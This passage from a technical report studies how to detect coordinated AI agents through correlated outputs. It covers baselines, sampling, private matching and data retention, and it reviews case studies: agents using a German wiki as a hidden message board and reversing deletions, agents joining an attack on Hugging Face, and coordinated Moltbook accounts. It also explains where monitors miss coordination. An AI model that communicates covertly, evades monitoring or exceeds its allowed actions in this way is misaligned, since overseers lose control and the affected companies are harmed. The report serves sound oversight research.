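| Impossible | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 |

The first F1 column comes from a spectral method that received the number of labelled accounts, and the second comes from a greedy search that did not. A live detector would not know the size of the group, so the second column is closer to what an operator should expect. Both columns count only the labelled accounts that appear in each network. When Iannucci and colleagues counted every account in the operation, the spectral method typically found 34% to 38% of them, even in easy networks.

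A dense group is poor evidence of coordination, as the last column confirms. Depending on which of the four null models was used, 181 to 192 of the 199 networks contained a group denser than chance. When the researchers pooled all types of action, a median of only 4% to 22% of the accounts that the spectral method returned belonged to the operation. Yet the returned accounts had pair scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the real operation's. The networks evidently contained tight groups of ordinary accounts, whereas the planted-block model assumes a single group and independent scores everywhere else.

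Groups of similar deployments are likely, since assistants that run on the same model and serve the same industry will resemble each other. A flagged group's average score also overstates the signal, because the group was selected for its high scores. An operator can judge the signal better by running the same search on deployments known to be unlinked and checking how strong their densest group is.

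### Combining several kinds of evidence

Two agents can resemble each other in wording, timing, the sources they read and the tools they use. If M kinds of evidence are independent and equally strong, adding their scores multiplies the signal by M but the standard deviation only by √M, so all the detection boundaries fall by a factor of √M. With four kinds of evidence, detecting ten correlated deployments among 1,000 would require a signal of about 1.8 in each kind, instead of 3.5 with only one kind. Small simulations by Iannucci and colleagues are consistent with this rule.

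The influence campaigns gained much less. Pooling seven types of action should lower the boundaries by a factor of about 2.6 if every pair has evidence of all seven. In the typical operation, a pair had evidence of only 1.34 types on average, which would give a factor of about 1.16. Different parts of an operation also used different types of action, so adding the types together diluted the strongest one. Every operation that was easy to detect in the pooled data was already easy to detect with one type of action alone.

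This favours recording every kind of evidence for all deployments over collecting a rich record for a few. It is also a reason to keep testing each kind of evidence separately, with a correction for the extra tests.

### How long a baseline takes

A count of N independent events has a relative error of about 1/√N, so measuring a baseline to within 10% takes about 100 events. The table shows how long that takes in the 40-deployment example.

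| What the operator counts | Normal rate | Time to collect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidences among all pairs | 15.6 an hour | 6.4 hours |
| Coincidences of one pair | 0.02 an hour | 7 months |
| Clusters of four | One in 48 days | 13 years |

The first figure is too low if the coincidences come in bursts, as they did with a shared favourite answer. The same precision then takes about 11.5 hours. Six hours of data also give a baseline for only those six hours. An operator who wants a separate baseline for each hour of the week collects about 16 coincidences per hourly slot each week, so reaching 100 in each slot takes more than six weeks.

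No deployment will stay unchanged for 13 years, so an operator can't measure the baseline for rare clusters by waiting. The operator can instead measure how often each answer occurs and simulate the clusters, but this magnifies measurement errors. The rate of clusters of four is proportional to the cube of the match probability, so overestimating that probability by 10% overestimates the cluster rate by 33%.

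The other solution is to shift one model's logs in time relative to another's. By the formula used in gravitational-wave searches, shifting about four days of logs in five-minute steps gives 13 years of artificial background. That background still reflects only those four days, and it omits correlations caused by shared news events.

By the same arithmetic, an operator would have to run a finished detector on unlinked deployments for three years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it raises at most one a year.

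### How sampling destroys clusters

To save money or protect users, each operator might share only a random 10% of its outputs. Both outputs in a coincidence are then sampled 1% of the time, and all four outputs in a cluster are sampled once in 10,000 times. The 15.6 coincidences an hour fall to about one every six hours, so measuring the baseline to within 10% takes 27 days instead of 6.4 hours. Even a large cluster is usually missed. If ten deployments give the same answer, the sample includes at least four of them only 1.3% of the time.

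Operators can avoid most of this loss if they all sample by content. Each applies the same hash function to the answer, such as the name of the town, and shares the output only if the hash falls in the lowest tenth of its range. Outputs that name the same town are then either all shared or all left out. This keeps about 10% of clusters whole, a thousand times as many as random sampling does, with roughly the same amount of shared data.

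The method depends on reducing matching outputs to the same text before hashing. For free text, the operators could hash the first shingle that MinHash selects. Two replies with a resemblance of 0.8 would then both be in the sample about 8% of the time.

Sampling a tenth of the towns can also yield much more than a tenth of the traffic, for example when the sample includes a town that accounts for 30% of all answers. The detector has no data on the other nine tenths of the towns until the operators change the hash key. They should change it regularly and keep it secret.

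Sampling by time is simpler. In each hour, all operators share everything from the same six-minute window, which is chosen unpredictably. This also preserves about 10% of short clusters, apart from the few that cross the window's edges, and it works with any match rule. But it misses every one-off event in the other 54 minutes.

### What each record has to contain

Outputs without their context can show that two deployments agreed, but do little to help an investigator find out why. A useful record needs at least six fields.

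| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Real coincidences fall outside the window, and lead–lag plots can show the wrong leader |
| Deployment and operator | One busy deployment looks like a cluster, and several deployments of one company look like separate companies |
| Model version and settings | An update looks like a new link, and the baseline mixes two models |
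| Prompt, or its hash | A question that many users copied looks like coordination |
| Output, or a fingerprint of it | The detector has nothing to match |
| Retrieved sources and messages | Four agents that read the same web page look like four agents in contact |

Clock errors are easy to overlook because they barely affect the false alarm rate. Unconnected outputs still coincide by chance as often as before, so the baseline looks normal, but linked outputs can fall outside the detection window. Suppose B follows A after a delay spread evenly between zero and ten seconds. If B's clock is eight seconds fast, a detector with a ten-second limit catches only a fifth of these replies.

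Even with synchronised clocks, operators' timestamps aren't directly comparable if they record different moments. One operator may log when a request arrives and another when the answer is complete, and a long answer can take half a minute to write. Recording both times solves this. It also lets an investigator check whether B received its prompt before A finished its answer, in which case B can't have copied the complete answer.

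Hashing prompts protects privacy but limits later analysis. The operator can tell from the hashes that two users sent identical text, but not that they asked the same question in different words, and can't replay the prompts. Hashing also does little to hide short prompts, because anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for the same values. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but the companies that share the key still can.

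### Who holds the records

No single party normally has all six fields for every deployment. A developer that serves its own model to customers sees their prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI keeps both in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. But a developer doesn't see traffic to its rivals' models or to copies of an openly available model that other people run.

A cloud host that offers models from several developers can see traffic to all of those developers' models. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS may keep data for safety and abuse prevention without sharing it with the model's provider. Routers, services that forward requests to models from many developers, can also see traffic to different developers' models, but only what customers choose to send through them.

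Platforms where agents post, trade or shop can record the actions of agents from every developer, with timestamps from one clock. They usually don't know which model produced an action or what prompt led to it. Outside observers have even less information, but they don't need anyone's permission to look. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages of the agents' message board from the wiki's edit history.

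Seeing only part of the traffic weakens detection more than the share seen suggests. Suppose an observer sees a random half of 1,000 deployments, including half of the linked ones. A linked group of 10 becomes 5 among 500, and the signal needed to detect it rises from 3.5 to 5.6. For a group of 50, it rises from 0.58 to 0.93. If all the linked deployments belong to companies outside the observer's view, the observer can't detect them however strong the signal is. *Fundamental Limits of Query-Based Subgraph Detection* studies the related problem of how many pairs a detector has to examine when it can't examine them all.

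Contracts also limit how long anyone keeps the data. Thirty days of logs from the 40 deployments contain about 11,000 pair coincidences, enough to measure the total rate to within about 1%. But that is only about 14 per pair, so the rate for each pair has an error of 26%, and the logs probably contain no chance clusters of four. If its contracts allow, an operator can build a longer baseline by keeping hourly counts of each answer after deleting the text. Investigators still can't replay the prompts behind a cluster once the text is gone.

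Some customers pay for *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. Providers began to compete on this in 2026. Starting June 9, Anthropic changed its terms for these customers, including those who used its models through cloud hosts. Businesses that wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company dropped the requirement in September after customers objected.

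OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for monitoring content while limiting OpenAI's access to it. Content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under customer-controlled keys. Software looks for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI mentions people coordinating across accounts as one reason for the system, but does not explain whether the software compares different customers' content. The system also works within only one provider, and a second company could not learn from an alert's category and severity which answer to look for.

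### Comparing outputs without revealing them

Companies could find clusters that span several of them without showing each other their logs. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a method for detecting network attacks that computes a private version of the cluster count. The protocol takes each institution's list of the internet addresses that contacted it and finds the addresses that appear on at least t lists. It reveals nothing about the other addresses beyond a small leak that the researchers consider negligible.

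Suppose the threshold is two. The companies share a secret key that turns each town into a number, and each company multiplies that number by its own position on the list of members. If a town becomes 5, company 1 sends a central computer 5 and company 3 sends 15. The line through the points (1, 5) and (3, 15) passes through the origin, so the computer can tell that the two companies have the same town. If company 3 had a different town whose number was 8, it would send 24, and the line would cross the vertical axis at −4.5 instead.

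The real protocol does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so an unmatched number looks random. For a threshold of four, it replaces the line with a cubic curve, so any three numbers reveal nothing. When four match, the central computer can identify which companies share an item but not what the item is. Only the companies that already have the item learn that it matched.

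For language models, an item could be a town and a ten-second time slot, with slots overlapping so that a boundary doesn't separate outputs that occur close together. Items match only if they are exactly equal, so the method suits labels and actions but not similarity scores.

The calculation took 170 seconds for 33 institutions with up to 144,045 addresses each, compared with several days for the best earlier method. Running time grows in proportion to the length of the lists, so lists a twentieth as long should take about nine seconds. It grows much faster with the number of participants, because the computer has to try every group of t participants. A thousand participants form about a million times as many groups of four as 33 do. The participants would therefore have to be companies rather than individual deployments, and four linked deployments split between two companies would count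 as only two participants.

The protocol also assumes that everyone follows the rules. A company could add items it doesn't have to find out whether others have them, or leave out items to hide its own part in a cluster. The protocol produces matches but no baseline. The companies could get one by agreeing to shift their time slots by different amounts and running the protocol again.

Approximate matching requires a different method. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe one from Microsoft, which runs several language model services that may not share users' prompts with each other. It removes names and other personal details from a suspicious prompt and calculates an embedding. It then keeps only the sign of each of the 768 numbers, as a 1 or a 0, and flips some of these bits at random. A bit keeps its true value with probability

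$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+1},$$

where a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, about 92 of the 768 bits flip. Two noisy fingerprints of the same text then differ in about 161 bits, compared with 384 for two random ones.

At this setting, the fingerprints matched paraphrased attack prompts with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash. At α = 0.25, F1 fell to 0.65 and false matches were about 23 times as common as at α = 3. The test was easier than a detector's task because the non-matching pairs were unrelated prompts, whereas a detector has to distinguish different answers to the same question. Gill and colleagues also tested prompts rather than outputs.

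The formal privacy guarantee for a whole text is very weak, although reconstructing the text may still be difficult in practice. At α = 2, each published bit is at most 7.4 times as likely under one original value as under the other, and these limits multiply across all 768 bits.

### What companies share today

Universities already pool this kind of data. Arpaci and colleagues report that 106 Canadian research and education institutions send their network logs, unencrypted, to a central organisation that looks for addresses in contact with several of them. AI developers have no comparable public arrangement.

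The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Meserole (2026), its executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

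These categories cover problems that a company has already recognised. A detector needs ordinary outputs from before anyone has recognised a problem, and the Frontier Model Forum does not list these among what its members share. Reporting to regulators comes later still. The Forum says incident reporting happens after an incident and usually runs one way, from industry to an authority.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, including new ways of coordinating with other models. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction, but noted the process remains internal and voluntary.

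Competition law makes continuous sharing harder. If rival companies exchanged their pricing agents' outputs every few seconds, the exchange could help them fix prices. A neutral organisation that receives only encrypted items and reports only clusters would reduce that risk, but the companies would still have to agree on the match rule, the threshold and who investigates an alarm.

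## What tests on real agent traffic have found

Researchers have no shared logs, so they have studied language model agents mainly through the agents' posts on public websites. In the best-documented case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's exchanged answers to timed research questions on DseWiki, a German-language programmers' wiki, in May and June 2026.

### How people found the agents on the wiki

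DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents began posting there, according to SiliconANGLE. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the dates of the agents' activity. They began posting lists of links on May 24. On June 2 the volunteer moderator noticed the posts and started deleting them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned briefly on July 1 and 2. Estimates of the total number of posts range from 15,000 to 18,000.

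The number of edits was enough to show that something was wrong, without comparing outputs. If 20 edits a decade were made at random times, three would fall on the same day about once in 100,000 years. People often save a page several times in a row, so a practical threshold would have to be higher than three a day, but 13,000 edits in a week would exceed any sensible threshold.

Outside researchers identified the agents only in late August, three months after the first posts. Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The researchers recognised agents on DseWiki by their superhuman speed and their focus on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests. About half of the users had names that suggested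 a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. But Seetharaman and Satter report that the visits came after the episode, and their sources say OpenAI discovered the activity some weeks before early September. OpenAI did not give a date in its statement.

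Output matching became useful once people knew about the wiki. A volunteer gave the researchers' data to his own agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. Within hours he was sharing sites that the first report had not mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group has linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. Shared rare phrases are good evidence of a link, but they don't identify who ran the agents, and volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company.

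The wiki case involved communication among one developer's agents, so it provides no evidence of how similar the outputs of different companies' models are, or of how well a detector could distinguish that similarity from coordination.

### A coordination test that could not fail

Murtuza used the wiki's published logs to test whether the timing of edits revealed coordination. The logs contain 14,591 saved edits and labels for 3,103 agent identities. The test takes pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counts how many come from different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and counts again each time.

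The first version of the test discarded every pair in which both revisions came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. This guaranteed that the count in the real data would be the highest possible. The p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give, was therefore not strong evidence of coordination.

A small example shows why this always produces a significant result. Suppose agents A, B and C edit a page in the order A, A, B, C. The four edits form six pairs, and the program discards the pair made up of A's two edits. The other five pairs all come from different agents. If we shuffle the names, the two As land in the discarded pair one time in six, and the count of pairs from different agents is again five. Otherwise they land in one of the other pairs, and the count falls to four. With ten such pages, each shuffled separately, only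 about one shuffle in 60 million would match the real count and none could exceed it, even if the agents had never been in contact.

Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs. The corrected test selects the pairs without using the names. It covers 606 agents with at least five edits each and leaves out eight unusually busy pages.

Of the 27,162 pairs in the corrected test, 24,052 (88.55%) came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, so edits by the same agent clustered more than chance would produce. Agents often edited a page several times in a row. The two-sided p-value was 0.001, again the smallest the test could give. The cross-agent share ranged from 78.70% to 94.37% depending on the minimum number of edits per agent, but there were always fewer cross-agent pairs than in the shuffled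 data.

Without a null model, the results would have looked very different. A simple rule that flags a revision when a different agent made the previous edit to the same page within the past 24 hours would have flagged 61.9% of all revisions.

### Why the timing test missed the messages

The agents were nevertheless passing messages to one another. Murtuza found relay language in 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in the main analysis (31.6%), including the word "relay", requests for an urgent status update, references to numbered rounds of questions, and signatures. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 revisions. Murtuza built the more specific list after reading what the agents wrote, then checked 132 of the flagged revisions and found at least one of the more specific terms in each. That check doesn't show how many messages the list misses, or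 whether other agents acted on the ones it found.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose one agent saves a page of answers six times, and two other agents each add a reply. The eight edits form 28 pairs. In 15 of them, both edits are by the first agent, so only 46% of the pairs are cross-agent. If we shuffled names across thousands of edits by hundreds of agents, that share would rise to nearly 100%. The agents are communicating through the page, but the test detects only that one agent edited it unusually often. An agent that reads the answers without replying doesn't appear in the revisions.

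The test also had little power to detect coordination. If the 606 agents had all been equally active, about one in 606 random pairs of revisions would have come from the same agent, or about 45 pairs in the shuffled data. Even if every real pair had come from different agents, the cross-agent count would have exceeded the expected number by only about 45. The real data contained 3,110 same-agent pairs, so ordinary editing sessions would have hidden any excess the test could have measured. Murtuza acknowledges the limited power and suggests a more elaborate shuffle that preserves more of the structure of relations between agents.

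The most suspicious fact is that hundreds of agents arrived at one obscure wiki, and even a better shuffle of names would not test whether this was a coincidence. Every shuffled version keeps the page and time of each revision, so the null model already includes their arrival. To test for coincidence, an analyst would need a baseline for how agents on similar tasks choose which websites to visit.

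### How eight pages took over the data

Murtuza left out eight general pages, such as the front page and the page for test edits. Including them would raise the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so they would supply 95% of the pairs in the test. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edits, and the front page alone had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents.

Including pages such as the wiki's front page and test page raises the cross-agent share from 88.55% to 95.17%. Many visitors edit such pages whether or not they have any contact with each other, just as unconnected travel assistants may all name the same popular town, so the increase doesn't show that the agents coordinated more there. Counting each agent only once per window, as a cluster count does, would limit this problem.

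Murtuza first removed the busy pages from the whole study. This was also a mistake, because it discarded the front page, which was some of the best evidence of a conflict. The agents had repeatedly vandalised it, and the moderator had restored it at least nine times. The final version excludes the busy pages only when it compares pairs and groups of agents.

In the wiki's logs, deletion and revision records named the same pages differently, which initially hid how agents responded to deletions. None of the 5,217 deletions matched a page with a known history until the names were corrected, after which 3,969 did. Pages averaged 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). This is weak evidence that deletions discouraged the agents, because someone has to edit a page before it can be deleted, and most of the activity on the wiki ended within days anyway.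 The logs also explicitly link 62 revisions, from 53 agent identities, to the deletions they reversed, which is much firmer evidence that agents persisted.

### Groups of agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents belong to thousands of people, so it resembles a collection of separate deployments more closely than the wiki does. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 30 days of its activity in a dataset called MoltGraph, which contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments.

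Their rule applies a cluster count to comments and upvotes. By default, at least five agents acting on the same item within ten minutes make a coordination episode, and overlapping windows count as one episode. The rule found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging 8.8 agents each.

Without a null model, it is unclear how many of these episodes would have occurred by chance. Suppose 1,000 unconnected agents each check the site every four hours, at random times, and one visit in ten leads to a comment on the top post. Ten-minute windows would then contain about 4.2 comments on average, and 40% of them would contain at least five. The rule would repeatedly flag the post just because it was popular.

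Posts with episodes received 506% more comments and upvotes in their first five days than matched posts from the same community and period. Part of this difference comes from how the posts were selected, as in Murtuza's first test. A post counts as having an episode only if five agents act on it within ten minutes, while the average post in the dataset has fewer than two comments.

Posts with episodes also appeared 243% more often in periodic snapshots of the site's feeds. This measure doesn't count the same comments twice, but a feed that favours popular posts will show them more often whether or not anyone coordinated. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe both figures as associations, not effects of coordination. When they excluded accounts linked to running the site, matched posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the two differences fell to 365% and 105%.

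Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The 13 episodes on comments averaged 4.15 agents, which is impossible if each episode needs at least five. The rule also found fewer episodes with a minimum of three agents in ten minutes (5,010) than with a minimum of five (5,479), although any group of five also meets the minimum of three. Merging overlapping windows could explain this if the figures count episodes, but the paper also gives 5,479 as a number of posts.

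The dataset's coordination labels combine the site's spam flags with bursts of activity. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that these labels can be wrong in either direction. Moderators may miss spam or flag it late, and a group of enthusiastic fans can produce the same burst as a manipulation campaign. A detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore recognise flagged bursts, which may or may not involve coordination.

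### Human influence and posting times

Agents that act together may be run by the same person, even if they have different names. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. People could also post directly as any agent.

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting, using 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. The site's agents run on OpenClaw, software that activates them at regular intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that autonomous agents should therefore post regularly, while human prompts should make the timing irregular. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap, and classified agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and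 those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

These thresholds can misclassify autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours may decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, its coefficient of variation is

$$\sqrt{1-p}.$$

The value is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts one time in ten has a value of 0.95, close to the threshold for human influence, even if no human ever prompts it.

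Service outages have an even larger effect, and Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for nearly 12 days, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.1 and count as human-influenced. Li does not describe any adjustment for the shutdown.

Li also uses the shutdown as the main test of the method. Agents needed new login credentials afterwards, so their owners had to reconnect them. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also attributes a rise in the autonomous share, from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% afterwards, to autonomous agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. Neither the content of posts nor the owners' profiles was significantly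 associated with timing, and Li acknowledges that the study had no posts of known origin to check the classification against.

The study's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made headlines, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion. Li traced six such themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six agents that wrote those first posts had a timing classification. If 15.3% of agents were autonomous, a random group of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). All six themes became less common after the shutdown, by factors of 1.6 to 7.2. Li sees this as a sign that most of them depended on human effort, but topics on a new site can fade quickly without any change in who is posting.

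### Four accounts with different words and similar timing

Li has better evidence of coordination among four accounts. They wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments collected up to February 5. Nearly all the comments with usable times appeared on that day. At least two of the accounts commented on the same post in 877 cases. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute.

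Separate programs that watched the same list of new posts might also comment close together, so the gaps need to be compared with those expected from independent accounts. Li reports that the four accounts responded an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If each had responded independently after an exponentially distributed delay with that mean, the median gap would have been 8.3 minutes, and only 8% of gaps would have been under a minute. The real gaps are much shorter, which suggests a common script or operator. The calculation is rough because an average of 12 minutes could also come from many fast responses and a few very slow ones.

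A detector that looked only for similar text would probably have missed these accounts. On a scale where higher values mean greater similarity, comments by different accounts in the group scored 0.160 on average, while comments by a single ordinary account scored 0.258. Li first attributes the four accounts to one operator because of their timing, but later allows for several operators or deliberately varied prompts. The timing is evidence of a link, but it can't show how many people were involved.

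The 12-second gap soon stopped being useful. The accounts switched to posting comments less than a second apart, and then their share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. In the full dataset, 39% of comments had no author name, so a detector can't count the agents behind them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. OpenAI says it means to keep its agents isolated from one another in most training and testing. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files during the period under review. About 700 of them joined the attack.

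METR (2026), a nonprofit that took part in the same investigation, reports that the attack began on July 11 and ended shortly after many of the agents' runs terminated on July 12. Seetharaman and Satter report that the attack went undetected for more than a week. Willison dates the message board's origin to around May 8, about two months before the attack.

The investigators could trace the links from the messages on the board and the agents' recorded reasoning, including their reasons for joining the attack, so they didn't need to infer contact from similar outputs. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that the researchers who studied DseWiki had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They could therefore learn much less about why the agents acted as they did.

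Access to Hugging Face records was also limited. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered about a week of activity and allowed investigators only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week.

### Delay, access and ground truth

The table compares the four cases. No group involved was running a live detector of correlated outputs, so the delays measure how long people took to notice or study the activity.

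| Case | Delay | Records | Null model | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 9 days for the moderator, three months for outside researchers | Public edit history and server logs | Shuffled agent names, applied later | Text of the messages, 62 recorded reversals of deletions |
| Hugging Face attack | More than a week | OpenAI's internal messages and reasoning logs | None needed to establish contact | Records of the communication itself |
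| MoltGraph | Studied afterwards | Public posts, comments and upvotes | None | Spam flags that nobody checked independently |
| Four Moltbook accounts | About a week from the main burst to Li's paper | Public posts and 11.6% of all comments | Independent arrivals, with no reported p-value | None |

Access to internal records did not guarantee faster detection. A volunteer with ordinary access to the wiki noticed the agents there in nine days, while OpenAI, which had internal records, took more than a week to detect the Hugging Face attack. The records were useful mainly afterwards, when investigators were trying to find out which agents had been in contact and why.

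None of the cases includes a group of agents known to be unconnected, so they can't be used to measure a detector's false alarm rate. A wiki revision without relay language may still come from an agent that read the messages, and Mukherjee and colleagues decline to treat unflagged agents as harmless. OpenAI's logs could supply a comparison group if they include agents that worked on the same tasks but never used the message board. An analyst could then give a detector only the agents' other outputs, without the messages, and test whether it can identify which agents had been in contact.
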